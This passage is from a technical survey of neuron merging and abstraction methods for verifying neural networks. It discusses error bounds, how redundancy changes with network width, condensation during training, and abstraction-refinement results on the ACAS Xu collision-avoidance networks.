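The bounds by Ashok and colleagues and by Chau and colleagues hold only for the finite set of inputs on which they measured the distances. Two neurons that agree on a sample can differ at nearby inputs within the region of a robustness query. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(3x − 2) are both 1 at x = 1, so their distance on that sample is zero, but at x = 1.1 they are 1.1 and 1.3.

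More samples help only in directions where the samples vary, so they would not have revealed the extra corner-pixel weights in the invented digit classifier.

This gap affects the method that Ashok and colleagues use to transfer proofs from the merged network to the original. They run DeepPoly, a verifier that computes bounds for each neuron, on the merged network and widen its bounds using ε. In their small example, the correct class scores at least 5 and the other class at most 4 on the merged network. After widening, these bounds become 5 − 2ε and 4 + ε, so the proof carries over only if ε is below 1/3. The widening is valid if ε limits the difference between merged neurons throughout the input region. But they define ε from sample inputs, and their proof applies it to the whole region without further argument. Their transferred results are therefore guaranteed only if a separate calculation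 confirms ε for the region.

The definition of ε is also conservative because it uses the Euclidean distance over all samples together, so two neurons that differ by 0.01 on each of 10,000 samples have a distance of 1. This makes ε larger than the difference on any one sample, but ε is still not a bound for the region.

The missing bound can come from the weights. For two neurons in the first hidden layer, the gap between their weighted sums can grow by at most the perturbation radius times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. If the weights differ by 0.05 on each of 784 pixels, two neurons with equal sums on an image can differ by up to about 0.39 within a radius of 0.01.

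Samples are still informative about similar inputs. Chau and colleagues reduced a 3×100 MNIST network by 30% and compared each replaced neuron's error on test images with its largest error on the training images. For some neurons the largest test error was higher, so the training maximum was not an upper bound. But the geometric mean over 100 test images was very small, and the observed errors were far below the worst-case bound. This supports using the reduced network as a classifier on ordinary images, though it does not rule out a large error somewhere in the region of a query.

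The output error over a whole region can also be computed directly. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) feed the same input to the original and reduced networks and add a final layer that subtracts one output from the other. Bounding the output of this joined network over the region bounds the error of the reduction. If the reduced network stays below the limit by more than that bound, the original also stays below the limit. The joined network is larger than the original, which makes the bound slow to compute. The calculation is worthwhile only if a fast method gives a good enough bound, or if the reduced network can be reused for many queries.

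### Replacing neurons by constants

Replacing a nearly constant neuron with a constant avoids the problem with samples, because the constant comes from the neuron's computed range over the whole region.

Liu and colleagues' Freeze step sets a neuron to whichever end of its range makes the output larger. They estimate the loss as half the width of the range, which is the distance from its midpoint to that end, but the loss on a particular input can be as much as the full width. At each step, their tool picks the neuron with the smallest midpoint, estimates the loss from freezing it and from merging it with each suitable neighbour, and takes the option with the smallest estimate.

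Earlier merges could make the ranges invalid, since changing one layer changes the values that later layers receive. Recomputing all ranges after each step would be slow. Liu and colleagues prove that any sequence of freezes and merges can be reordered so that all the freezes come first, starting from the last layer, without changing the resulting network. In that order, each freeze happens while the layers before it are still unchanged, so the ranges from the original network remain valid and the tool needs to compute them only once.

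Ladner and Althoff call their groups of nearly constant neurons merge buckets. A bucket with centre y and tolerance t contains every neuron in a layer whose whole range lies between y − t and y + t. If neuron i has the range [lᵢ, uᵢ] and outgoing weight wᵢ, the interval that the tool adds to the next layer's bias is the sum of all the wᵢ · [lᵢ, uᵢ], and its width is

|w₁|(u₁ − l₁) + |w₂|(u₂ − l₂) + …

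For example, a bucket with centre 0.5 and tolerance 0.05 could hold one neuron that ranges from 0.46 to 0.50 and another that ranges from 0.51 to 0.54. If their outgoing weights are 2 and −1, they contribute 0.92 to 1.00 and −0.54 to −0.51. These add up to a bias between 0.38 and 0.49, with a width of 2 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.03 = 0.11.

This error term does not depend on the centre y. Removing a neuron that stays near 0.5 gives the same error term as removing one that stays near 3, if their ranges are equally narrow and their weights equally large. So the neurons do not have to resemble each other, as long as each is nearly constant.

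Ladner and Althoff choose the bucket centres in two ways. Static buckets use the values at which an activation function levels off, which is 0 for ReLU. With a tolerance of zero, a static ReLU bucket contains only neurons that are always off. Dynamic buckets use the midpoints of the neurons' ranges. The tool finds a suitable tolerance by binary search, starting with a very small target size for the network and raising that size whenever the proof fails. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses the same construction to find provable explanations of a network's decisions.

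The error depends mainly on the ranges of the neurons' values. In the first hidden layer, a neuron's sum varies by at most twice the perturbation radius times the total of its absolute incoming weights. With 784 weights that average 0.03 in absolute value, the range is up to 0.47 wide at a radius of 0.01 and up to 0.047 wide at a radius of 0.001. If the outgoing weight is 0.1, removing the neuron adds an interval of width 0.047 at the larger radius and 0.0047 at the smaller one.

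Ranges in later layers are harder to keep narrow. Interval bound propagation can multiply their width at each layer by the total absolute incoming weight, even when the true ranges are much narrower. Ladner and Althoff limit this growth by using intervals for only one step ahead and zonotopes otherwise. Zonotopes are geometric shapes that represent how the values of different neurons vary together.

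Interval biases also remove the need to sort neurons by sign, because each interval covers both directions. However, the verifier treats the intervals in different biases as independent. Suppose a deleted neuron ranges from 0 to 1 and feeds two neurons with weight 1, and the output is the difference between those two. If both are on, the deleted neuron doesn't affect the output, but the intervals allow a change of up to 1 in either direction. Sorting by sign has a similar drawback, because a neuron's two copies can take different values after abstraction.

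### Worst-case and typical error in a wide layer

Suppose a tool removes n neurons from a layer about n neurons wide and replaces each with another neuron or a constant that differs from it by at most 0.1 anywhere in the region. All n neurons feed the same neuron in the next layer, with weights of size 1/√n. Common initialization methods use roughly this scale so that sums stay about the same size as the width increases.

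In the worst case, every error pushes the sum in the same direction. The total is then

n × (1/√n) × 0.1 = 0.1√n,

which is 1.0 for 100 neurons and 2.0 for 400.

If the errors are independent and average zero, they mostly cancel. The variance of the total is n × (1/n) × σ² = σ², where σ is the standard deviation of a single error. Since no error exceeds 0.1, σ is at most 0.1, so the total is typically around 0.1 or less at any width. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, the chance of a total beyond 0.5 is less than one in 100,000. A test on 10,000 images would probably not reveal such an error, but a proof still has to rule it out.

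| Neurons in the layer | Typical error if all are replaced | Worst-case error if all are replaced | Replacements that keep the worst case within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 or less | 1.0 | 50 (50%) |
| 400 | 0.1 or less | 2.0 | 100 (25%) |
| 10,000 | 0.1 or less | 10.0 | 500 (5%) |

The last column assumes a margin of 0.5. If widening the layer doesn't make its neurons more alike, a tool can remove more neurons in total but a smaller share of the layer. If the tool only had to preserve accuracy on test images, it might be able to remove nearly all of them.

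How much the errors cancel also depends on how the tool merges neurons. Replacing a neuron with a representative can raise or lower the output, so errors can offset one another, but the sound max/min rule and Freeze allow errors in only one direction. If the errors lie between 0 and 0.1, average 0.05 and all raise the sum, the typical total is 0.05√n, or 0.5 for 100 neurons and 1.0 for 400. Such an over-approximation therefore becomes less precise as width grows, even on ordinary inputs.

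The true worst case may be well below 0.1√n, because there may be no single input that produces the largest error in every neuron. Suppose the neurons and their representatives are all in the first hidden layer and on throughout the region, so that each error is a linear function of the inputs. If the differences between their weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, different neurons reach their largest errors at different inputs. A tool that bounds each error separately would find a total of 0.1√n, but one that adds the linear functions before computing a bound would again find about 0.1 when the network has many inputs. Part of the growth in the bound with width therefore comes from bounding the errors separately, although unstable neurons make the more precise calculation harder.

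### How quickly neurons must become alike

With separate bounds and weights of size 1/√n, the error per neuron must shrink at least as fast as 1/√n to keep the total error from growing with width. For example, when the width quadruples, the largest difference between a neuron and its replacement must at least halve. It must shrink even faster for the wider network to allow a larger share of merges within the same margin.

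This requirement applies to an error that passes through one set of weights. Passing through another layer of n neurons with weights of the same size multiplies the bound by √n again, to 0.1n. The difference per neuron then has to fall by a factor of four each time the width quadruples. Neurons that are off reduce the growth, since they pass on no error.

The worst-case error depends on the size of the weights as well as their number. If the weights shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n as the width n grows, their absolute values always sum to 1 and the worst-case error stays at 0.1. The same is true if most of the weights are zero and this sum stays fixed.

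When neurons are replaced by constants, a smaller input region can reduce the merging error, just as greater similarity does. In the first hidden layer, halving the perturbation radius halves the bound on each neuron's range, which offsets a fourfold increase in width. However, the query sets the radius, so a developer cannot reduce it just to make the proof easier.

Adding neurons at random would not make them alike quickly enough. If n points are scattered evenly in d dimensions, the typical distance from a point to its nearest neighbour shrinks like n^(−1/d). A first-layer neuron can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its incoming weights, so d is the number of inputs. When the number of neurons quadruples, the distance halves if there are two inputs, falls by 24% if there are five, and falls by less than 0.2% if there are 784. For most networks, extra width can help this kind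 of proof only if training makes neurons more alike or their weights smaller.

Real images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so neurons can start to produce similar outputs on them much sooner than their weights become similar. A robustness query lets every pixel vary independently, including in combinations that never occur in real images.

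## Width experiments: how much redundancy appears when only accuracy must survive

A tool that only has to preserve accuracy on test images can merge neurons that give similar outputs on such images, without bounding the error on other inputs. In experiments under this looser condition, wide networks shrank by a much larger percentage than narrow ones, at least on easy tasks.

### The MNIST sweep

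Ashok and colleagues trained fully connected MNIST networks of different sizes, usually for at most ten passes through the data. They then reduced each network layer by layer, starting with the first hidden layer. They grouped the neurons in each layer using k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting points into k groups, and the neuron closest to a group's centre represented that group. They chose the number of groups by binary search, allowing a loss of at most one percentage point in test accuracy.

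For networks with six hidden layers, the results were as follows. The average number of neurons left per layer follows from the share removed.

| Neurons per layer | Share removed | Average left per layer | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7% | 47 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 87 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 30.2% | 140 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 39.9% | 180 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 61.7% | 383 | 0.01 |

The share of neurons removed rises with each increase in width, but so does the number left. A network 20 times as wide keeps about eight times as many neurons. If the task needed a fixed number, the number left would level off, but it is still rising at a width of 1,000. However, the widest network lost only 0.01 points of accuracy out of the one point allowed, so a better search might have removed more neurons.

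Depth had no clear effect. With 100 neurons per layer, networks with three, four, five and six hidden layers shrank by 15.5%, 15.5%, 21.2% and 13.3%. Their accuracy losses ranged from 0.10 to 0.41 points, so the comparison is not quite even. Ashok and colleagues give one figure per architecture, and differences of a few points could come from chance variation between training runs.

The width effect is large, and it also appears in repeated experiments. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) reports tests on two small datasets, Californian house prices and handwritten digits, with several networks per width and 50 random prunings of each network. The pruned networks again performed better as the original width increased.

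### Why later layers shrink to about 30 neurons

In another experiment, Ashok and colleagues reduced networks with 50 to 500 neurons per layer until their accuracy fell to about 95%. The fourth, fifth and sixth hidden layers all shrank to around 30 neurons, whatever their original width, while earlier layers kept more. Ashok and colleagues conjecture that the early layers extract most of the necessary information and the later ones pass on a low-dimensional summary. The order of reduction does not explain why the early layers kept more neurons, because the tool reduced them first, before any of the permitted accuracy loss had been used up.

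The figure of 30 depends on the lower accuracy target. In a 6×50 network, cutting three layers from 50 neurons to 30 removes 60 of the 300 neurons, or 20%. Under the one-point limit, the same architecture shrank by only 5.7%. Thirty neurons per layer may therefore be enough for 95% accuracy but not for the original accuracy.

A recent theorem makes a fixed width plausible. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ziyin, 2026) proves that for any wide network of a certain kind, a narrow network of the same depth computes approximately the same function. The narrow network's width does not depend on the original width. It is of order (log(1/ε))^d, where ε is the permitted error and d is the effective input dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the inputs can vary.

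The theorem covers analytic activation functions, which are smooth, so it does not apply to ReLU. It also guarantees only that a narrow network exists, so a tool that merges existing neurons may be unable to find it. The bound is small only when d is small. With ε = 0.01 and constants ignored, it is about 21 neurons for d = 2 and about 90 million for d = 12. The bound would be useless for a robustness query that lets all 784 pixels vary independently.

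### Replacing neurons with linear combinations

A tool can remove more neurons if it does not need a close match for each one. For example, a neuron that equals the sum of two others may resemble neither. Clustering would then keep it, but a linear combination of those two can replace it.

LiNNA, the tool that Chau and colleagues built on this idea, keeps some of the neurons in each layer as a "basis" and replaces the others with linear combinations of them. It calculates the coefficients by least squares on sample images. To choose the basis, the slower version tries removing each neuron in every layer and picks the one whose removal does the least damage. The faster version keeps the neurons whose values vary most. On a 3×100 MNIST network, the slower version took 47 seconds on average and the faster one about 1.5 seconds, with slightly lower accuracy. Ashok and colleagues' clustering method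 took about three minutes.

In networks with four hidden layers of at least 400 neurons each, LiNNA removed 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, while Prabhakar's bisimulation, which compares weights, removed 55%. Clustering by activations came between the two in a comparison on a 3×100 network. Adding more layers of 100 neurons made LiNNA's reduced networks slightly more accurate and bisimulation's slightly less accurate, so depth again mattered little.

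The same pattern appeared on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in MNIST's format. LiNNA could remove about 50% of the neurons in a 6×50 network and 70% in a 6×200 network, leaving averages of 25 and 60 neurons per layer. These figures are not directly comparable with the MNIST sweep, because Chau and colleagues judged them from accuracy curves without a fixed limit on accuracy loss.

Wide layers do not necessarily contain many redundant neurons. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the accuracy of 3×100 networks stayed fairly stable until LiNNA had removed about 60% of the neurons. The accuracy of a 3×2500 network for CIFAR-10 had no such stable range, although the network was 25 times as wide. Chau and colleagues suspect that the networks' size and accuracy explain the difference, since fully connected networks are hard to train well on CIFAR-10.

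They also tested which neurons mattered most after a reduction. They reduced MNIST networks to half their size, collected 1,000 images whose labels had changed, and restored neurons until each label was correct again. One method tried every removed neuron and restored the most helpful one. It typically needed only one or two neurons per image, mostly from the first hidden layer, which agrees with the finding that early layers have less redundancy. But correcting the label of one image is much easier than excluding every violation in a region.

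### Why similar activations are more common than similar weights

Two neurons can have very different weights and still give the same output on every image in the dataset. For example, if two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in the data, then the neurons ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) are always equal there. But their weights on each pixel differ by 1, so a method that compares weights would not merge them.

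If the weights of two neurons differ by a vector d, their weighted sums on an input x differ by d · x. The average squared difference over the dataset is dᵀCd, where C is the matrix of average products xᵢxⱼ. Comparing activations takes C into account, so a weight difference counts only in directions where it affects the sums on the data, whereas comparing weights treats all directions as equally important.

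Pixels that are black in every training image are an extreme case. The training update for a weight is proportional to its input, so a weight on a pixel that is always zero keeps its random starting value unless weight decay, a training penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, changes it. Bisimulation compares these leftover values. Activations on the training images do not depend on them, but a robustness query does, as with the corner pixel in the invented digit classifier. At least part of the extra redundancy that activations reveal is therefore of no direct use in a proof.

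LiNNA's advantage came more from using activations than from using linear combinations. When Chau and colleagues ran it on a 5×100 network using only the weights, it did worse than bisimulation at small reductions and better at large ones. The two methods that used activations generally preserved more accuracy than those that used only weights.

An experiment by Kuniya and Ohkubo in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (October 2026) complicates this conclusion. They trained ten MNIST networks with hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, using the sigmoid activation function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, instead of ReLU. At strong compression, grouping neurons by their weights preserved more accuracy than grouping them by their values on 10,000 images. The trend was the same on Fashion-MNIST, though weaker.

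The comparison of weights included outgoing weights, which bisimulation leaves out. Outgoing weights can help because neurons with equal outgoing weights can merge without error even when their values differ, provided that one neuron can reproduce their average. For example, two neurons with values 0.2 and 0.8 and outgoing weights of 1 contribute 1.0 to the next layer, and so does a single neuron with their average value, 0.5, and an outgoing weight of 2. Using one of the original neurons as the representative, with the same outgoing weight of 2, would give 0.4 or 1.6 instead.

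The most accurate method grouped neurons by their weights, then fitted each new neuron to the average activation of its group. Kuniya and Ohkubo did not test ReLU networks, and their fitting method requires inverting the activation function, which is impossible for ReLU.

### How spare neurons multiply with width

The sweeps measure how many neurons a tool can remove but do not explain why training produces removable neurons. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) distinguish prunable neurons, which can be removed without changing the output much, from redundant neurons, whose values are linear combinations of other neurons' values.

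They trained several architectures at widths from a quarter to four times the usual size, on tasks that included CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To measure prunability, they deleted random neurons until 20% of the test labels changed. To measure redundancy, they counted the directions needed to explain 95% of the variation in a layer's values and treated any neurons beyond that number as redundant.

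In most of the experiments, doubling the width more than doubled the number of spare neurons. In an untrained network, the number would only double on average, so training must contribute to the increase. The number of neurons that were not spare also increased, but less than doubled, as in the MNIST sweep. On ImageNet, the number of prunable neurons grew much faster than the width, while the number of redundant ones grew about as fast as the layers.

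The number of redundant neurons also grew faster than width in networks that had memorised random labels, where there was no pattern to learn. This suggests that redundancy does not arise only because the tasks are simple and their patterns take few neurons to learn. Weight decay and other common forms of regularisation had only modest effects. The initial weights mattered more. Networks that differed only in the spread of these weights developed different proportions of prunable and redundant neurons.

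A redundant neuron may still be hard to merge. Casper and colleagues point out that two identical neurons can have large outgoing weights that nearly cancel. For example, if both neurons have the value u and their outgoing weights are 50.5 and −49.5, together they contribute u. Merging them doesn't change the output if they are exactly equal, but if their values differ by 0.01 somewhere in the region, it changes the output by about 0.5. The weights' opposite signs also prevent a sound merge under the inc and dec rule unless the two neurons are exactly equal.

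### Clones in the last hidden layer

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) propose that a layer first uses extra neurons to represent new features of the data, and that beyond a critical width, further neurons repeat features already present.

To test this, they kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer and deleted the rest without retraining. Beyond a critical size, the subset still classified almost every training image correctly. They call a subset of at least this size a clone. The critical size was about 50 of 512 neurons for deciding whether an MNIST digit is odd or even, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10, and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The full layers were therefore wide enough for about ten, five and five clones, respectively.

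A linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly from one clone, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. So a clone repeats the information in the layer as a whole, but its individual neurons need not have close matches elsewhere in the layer. In a network of this kind, replacing neurons with linear combinations of others should remove more of them than replacing them with single representatives, as the LiNNA experiments found.

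Removing clones still reduces accuracy somewhat, because the full network averages out their errors. Above the critical size, the excess test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons kept. Keeping a quarter of the neurons would therefore double the excess error. This matters little if the excess is already small, but it makes the measured redundancy depend on how much accuracy loss is allowed.

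Clones appeared only when training used weight decay and continued until the network made no errors on the training set. The same CIFAR-10 architecture did not develop clones without weight decay. A ResNet50, a common image classifier, did not develop them when trained on ImageNet, even with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer. That network still misclassified about 8% of its training images.

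These conditions need not conflict with the finding of Casper and colleagues that redundancy increases even without explicit regularisation, because the two studies measure different things. A layer can lie close to a small number of well-chosen directions even if a random subset of its neurons does not capture them all. Clones are also unlikely to explain the MNIST sweep, because Ashok and colleagues mention no weight decay and stopped training when the loss on held-out images stopped falling, without waiting for zero training error. Their tool could choose its representatives, so it did not need clones.

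### Condensation during training

Another explanation concerns the weights themselves. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, review evidence that neurons in the same layer gather into groups with similar outputs during training. They call this condensation. When the incoming weights of two ReLU neurons point in the same direction, so that one set is a positive multiple α of the other, the neurons merge exactly:

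a₁ · ReLU(α w·x) + a₂ · ReLU(w·x) = (αa₁ + a₂) · ReLU(w·x).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the outgoing weights, and w includes the bias. This redundancy holds for any verification query because the incoming weights are proportional.

In one experiment, a layer of 100 ReLU neurons learned a one-variable function made from four ReLUs. The initial weights were tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The neurons' weights soon aligned along a few directions, and the number of directions increased as training continued and the fit improved.

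Small starting weights make neurons more likely to align in the same direction. They keep the network's output close to zero, so the error that drives training is almost the same whatever the individual weights are. All neurons in the layer follow the same equation of motion, so if it has only a few stable directions, many neurons must end up sharing one.

Condensed solutions exist at any width. If a neuron in a narrow network is split into two copies that divide its outgoing weight between them, the output stays the same. If training could stop at that point in the narrow network, it could also stop at the corresponding point in the wider one. The overview calls this the embedding principle. Whether training actually produces such duplicates in a wide network depends partly on the starting weights.

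The overview describes two training regimes for a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, in the limit of infinite width. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the initial incoming and outgoing weights. If the product s₁s₂ shrinks more slowly than 1/m, the incoming weights barely change during training relative to their initial size. If the product shrinks faster than 1/m and the outgoing weights do not start too small relative to the incoming ones, the relative change grows without limit, and condensation occurs in this regime.

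Two common initialisation methods fall outside it. He initialisation gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. As the hidden layer widens, s₁ stays fixed and s₂ shrinks like 1/√m, so the product shrinks too slowly. Glorot initialisation uses a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs plus outputs, so both s₁ and s₂ shrink like 1/√m and the product is exactly at the boundary. The theorem therefore does not predict condensation under either method, but it does not settle what happens in networks of ordinary width or with many layers. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper on smooth activation functions, and *On the dynamics of three-layer neural networks* (2024) extend the theory, but only to shallow networks.

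Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, can produce condensation from ordinary starting weights. The remaining neurons must compensate for those that are off, so training favours neurons that can replace one another. In experiments that the overview describes, training with dropout also reached a low error faster than training from small initial weights.

Partial condensation appears in larger networks too. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the last convolutional layer had clear groups of similar neurons, while the first layer had much less grouping, matching the pattern across layers in the MNIST sweep. In a small convolutional network for MNIST, the neurons' outputs were more alike than their weights. But Xu and colleagues caution in their overview that condensation is not always extreme, and that merging neurons in a partly condensed network can reduce its accuracy.

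### Width and spare capacity in larger networks

The MNIST sweeps cannot separate the effect of width from that of spare capacity. The task stays the same while the network grows, so each wider network also has more neurons than the task requires. A direct test would vary task difficulty at a fixed width, or increase both together. The CIFAR-10 network with 2,500 neurons per layer and the ResNet50 with 8,192 in its last hidden layer suggest that difficulty matters, but they also differ from the MNIST networks in architecture, training or accuracy.

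Recent measurements show that much of a transformer's width is also compressible. *CORP* (2026) examines DeiT-Base, a transformer image classifier with 3,072 hidden neurons in each feedforward block. The effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions account for most of the variation in the neurons' values, rarely exceeded 350. In some later layers, more than 90% of the activations were close to zero.

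Networks of the same width can use different numbers of independent directions. *DOTResize* (2025) compares two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both with a width of 4,096. In many early layers, far fewer directions accounted for 99% of the variation in Mistral than in Llama. Width sets an upper limit on the number of independent directions, but the data, the training and other design features can determine how many the network uses.

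*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) reports that in a 130-million-parameter model built like Meta's Llama, the number of dominant directions grew roughly as the width to the power 0.60, so doubling the width increased that number by about 52%. A broader count, which gives more weight to minor directions, slightly more than doubled when the width doubled. Most of the added capacity therefore went into many small variations rather than exact copies of existing neurons.

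## Verification experiments on small collision-avoidance networks

Several groups have tested abstraction refinement on verification queries for the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with conflicting results. In one evaluation, the final networks had about 104 neurons on average, a third of the original size. In another, the same method produced networks with more than twice as many neurons as the original.

### Safety queries that ended on a larger network

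Elboher and colleagues combined their method with Marabou, an exact solver based on the Reluplex algorithm, and allowed 20 hours per query. They first compared starting from full merging, which leaves at most 24 hidden neurons in an ACAS Xu network, with starting from merging limited by sample inputs. Full merging was almost always faster, contrary to their expectation. They suggest that its coarse networks are so easy to check that the extra rounds of refinement add little time. In the full-merging runs that finished, the final network had 268.8 neurons on average, 13% fewer than the original 310.

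They then compared full merging with Marabou alone on 90 safety queries, two properties for each of the 45 networks. The abstraction tool solved 58 queries and Marabou solved 35. On the queries that both solved, the median time was 1,045 seconds (about 17 minutes) with abstraction and 63,671 seconds (nearly 18 hours) without it. But the final networks had 385 neurons on average, 24% more than the originals.

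The copying step can increase the hidden layers to 1,200 neurons, which explains how the final networks could be larger than the original, but not why they were so much easier to verify. Elboher and colleagues presume that many of the original neurons were still merged, since 385 neurons is less than a third of the size after copying.

Merging can also make neurons stable, and the worst case depends on the number of unstable neurons. In the invented three-neuron network at the start, all three neurons are unstable when the inputs range from 0 to 1, so a solver may have to check eight cases. The fully merged network, 3 · ReLU(3x₁ + x₂), has a single neuron that is always on, so the solver needs only one linear program. After one refinement, the network has two unstable neurons and four cases. In general, merging raises the sums of inc neurons and lowers those of dec neurons, so a merged neuron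 can be always on or always off even if the neurons it replaced were not. Elboher and colleagues did not count unstable neurons, so the size of this effect in their experiment is unknown.

The mean of 385 neurons covers all 58 solved queries, whereas the median times cover only the queries that both tools solved, at most 35. Final network sizes could also have varied widely around that mean. A fully merged network has about 30 neurons, including inputs and output, and as many as 40 of the 58 queries could have ended at that size if refinement had restored the networks for the other 18 to almost 1,200 neurons. Some queries may also have ended early because the solver found a genuine counterexample on a coarse network.

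### Robustness queries with a low median and more timeouts

For their robustness test, Elboher and colleagues chose 20 input points for each network, which gave 900 queries. They sampled points at random and kept those where the best advice scored much lower than the second best (the lowest score wins). Each query tested whether the second-best advice could overtake the best within a perturbation radius of 0.1, a value they describe as arbitrary.

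Marabou alone solved 893 of the 900 queries, and the abstraction tool solved 805. On those 805, the median time was 0.026 seconds with abstraction and 15.07 seconds without it. The final networks had 104.4 neurons on average, a reduction of 66%.

For a typical query in this set, abstraction was nearly 600 times as fast as Marabou alone. But it left 95 of the 900 queries unsolved after 20 hours each, a total of 1,900 hours, while Marabou alone left seven, a total of 140 hours. Someone who needed answers to all 900 queries would have done better with Marabou alone.

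A median runtime of 0.026 seconds leaves little time for refinement, so at least half of the solved queries probably ended on the fully merged network or very soon after. The average network size is consistent with this. If 87% of the solved queries had ended at 30 neurons and the rest at 600, the average would be about 104.

### A retest with much larger final networks

Liu and colleagues later compared the same method with their own tool, NARv, using Marabou as the solver for both. They used four smaller radii, with 900 queries for each radius and a limit of one hour per query. The table gives the number of queries solved and, in brackets, the average number of hidden neurons in the final networks. The original network has 300 hidden neurons.

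| Radius | NARv | Elboher and colleagues, full merging | Elboher and colleagues, merging limited by samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 (271) | 884 (828) | 892 (860) |
| 0.02 | 881 (210) | 731 (824) | 815 (882) |
| 0.03 | 893 (212) | 368 (784) | 497 (887) |
| 0.04 | 886 (229) | 233 (684) | 327 (884) |

NARv reduced the hidden layers by 10% to 30%, while both versions of the older method ended with more than twice the original number of neurons. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the older method quadrupling the network before merging, since NARv at most doubles it. This can explain only part of the gap, because halving the older method's sizes under full merging would still give 342 to 414 neurons, well above NARv's. NARv can also freeze neurons that hardly vary within the query's region, whereas the older method merges by weights alone.

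The fourfold growth cannot explain why the two evaluations of the older method disagree, because the networks that ended with 104.4 neurons had grown by the same factor.

### What could explain the disagreement

Most of the differences in design should have made the networks in the retest smaller. The radii were 2.5 to 10 times smaller, which makes a property easier to prove. The shorter time limit should also have lowered the average size, because it excludes queries that take between one and 20 hours, which have usually been through more refinement. The two papers count neurons differently, but including inputs and outputs adds only about ten.

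Averaging only over solved queries distorts the sizes. Under full merging, the average size in the retest fell from 828 to 684 as the radius grew, while the number of solved queries fell from 884 to 233. The average probably fell because only the easier queries still finished in time, not because the networks became easier to abstract at larger radii. But this effect is too small to explain the original test's average of 104.4. Even if all 95 unsolved queries in that test had ended on the complete network of about 1,200 neurons, the average over all 900 would have been about 221, still below 310.

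The choice of input points is a better candidate. Elboher and colleagues selected points with a wide gap between the best and second-best scores, which leaves room for a large merging error. Liu and colleagues say they used the same ACAS Xu benchmark but give no rule for choosing points. They also describe their property as keeping the classification unchanged, which requires the best advice to beat all four alternatives. If they encoded it that way, one alternative with a close score could force the tool to refine.

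There is reason to doubt that the queries were otherwise the same. The older method's merge rule does not use the input region, so full merging produces the same network at every radius. If that network proves a property within 0.1 of a point, it also proves it within 0.01. The original median time suggests that at least half of the solved queries ended on the fully merged network. In the retest at 0.01, the share was at most about 32%. It could have been that high only if all the other solved queries ended at 1,200 hidden neurons, since the average was 828.

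Genuine counterexamples to many of the queries at radius 0.1 could also explain the gap. A larger region is more likely to contain a counterexample, and the loop stops as soon as it finds one, sometimes on a very small network. Elboher and colleagues expected the properties to hold for small radii, but they do not report how many held at 0.1. The input points, the exact form of the property, genuine counterexamples and differences in the software therefore all remain possible explanations. The radius can help to explain the gap only through genuine counterexamples, and the time limit would have the opposite effect.

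### When refinement becomes expensive

Refinement splits off one neuron at a time, so a fully merged network needs about 800 splits to grow from 24 hidden neurons to 828. A tool may make several splits between solver calls, but it still has to choose each one and check progressively larger networks. Liu and colleagues counted each unsolved query as one hour. After subtracting those hours, the solved queries in the retest at radius 0.01 averaged about 1,330 seconds each under full merging.

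The retest also reversed the earlier finding about initial merging. Using sample inputs to limit the initial merging solved more queries than full merging at every radius, and at 0.01 it took 629 seconds on average, compared with 1,373 for full merging. The reversal makes sense if full merging is best for queries that need almost no refinement and limited merging is best for the rest.

A small example from *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, by Elazar Cohen, Elboher, Barrett and Katz, shows how all the work spent on abstraction and refinement can be wasted. The network is y = 3 · ReLU(10x) + 4 · ReLU(x), x lies between 20 and 21, and the property is that y never exceeds 800. The true maximum is 714. Merging the two neurons gives 7 · ReLU(10x), which is at least 1,400, so every input is a spurious counterexample. The only possible refinement restores the original network.

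Cohen and colleagues avoid this by changing the limit as well as the network. The merged network's output is always at least 1,400 and the original's is at most 714, so merging adds at least 686 at every input. The tool can therefore raise the limit for the merged network from 800 to 1,486. The merged network's maximum output is 1,470, so the proof succeeds without refinement.

On the ACAS Xu robustness queries, with a two-hour timeout, the ordinary loop finished 397 queries and timed out on 501, while the version with adjusted limits finished 851 and timed out on 49. The gain depended on how the bounds were computed. With interval bound propagation, the adjusted version also finished only 397 queries. An adjustment is possible only when the computed lower bound for the merged network exceeds the computed upper bound for the original, and loose bounds rarely meet this condition.

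On queries that both versions solved, however, the ordinary loop was faster in 272 cases and the new version in 115. The ordinary loop also needed fewer refinement steps in 73 cases, and the new version in two. The adjustment therefore helped mainly with queries that the ordinary loop could not finish, and on easier queries the extra bound calculations often took more time than they saved.

Another improvement lets the solver reuse results from earlier rounds. If it has ruled out a combination of on and off neurons on a coarse network, it can sometimes skip the corresponding combinations after refinement. With a two-hour limit, this reduced timeouts on 900 robustness queries from 116 to 95 and the number of search states visited by 21.5%. The bookkeeping took 82 of an average 885 seconds. Much of the time refinement takes must therefore come from something other than repeated search, such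 as the size of the refined networks.

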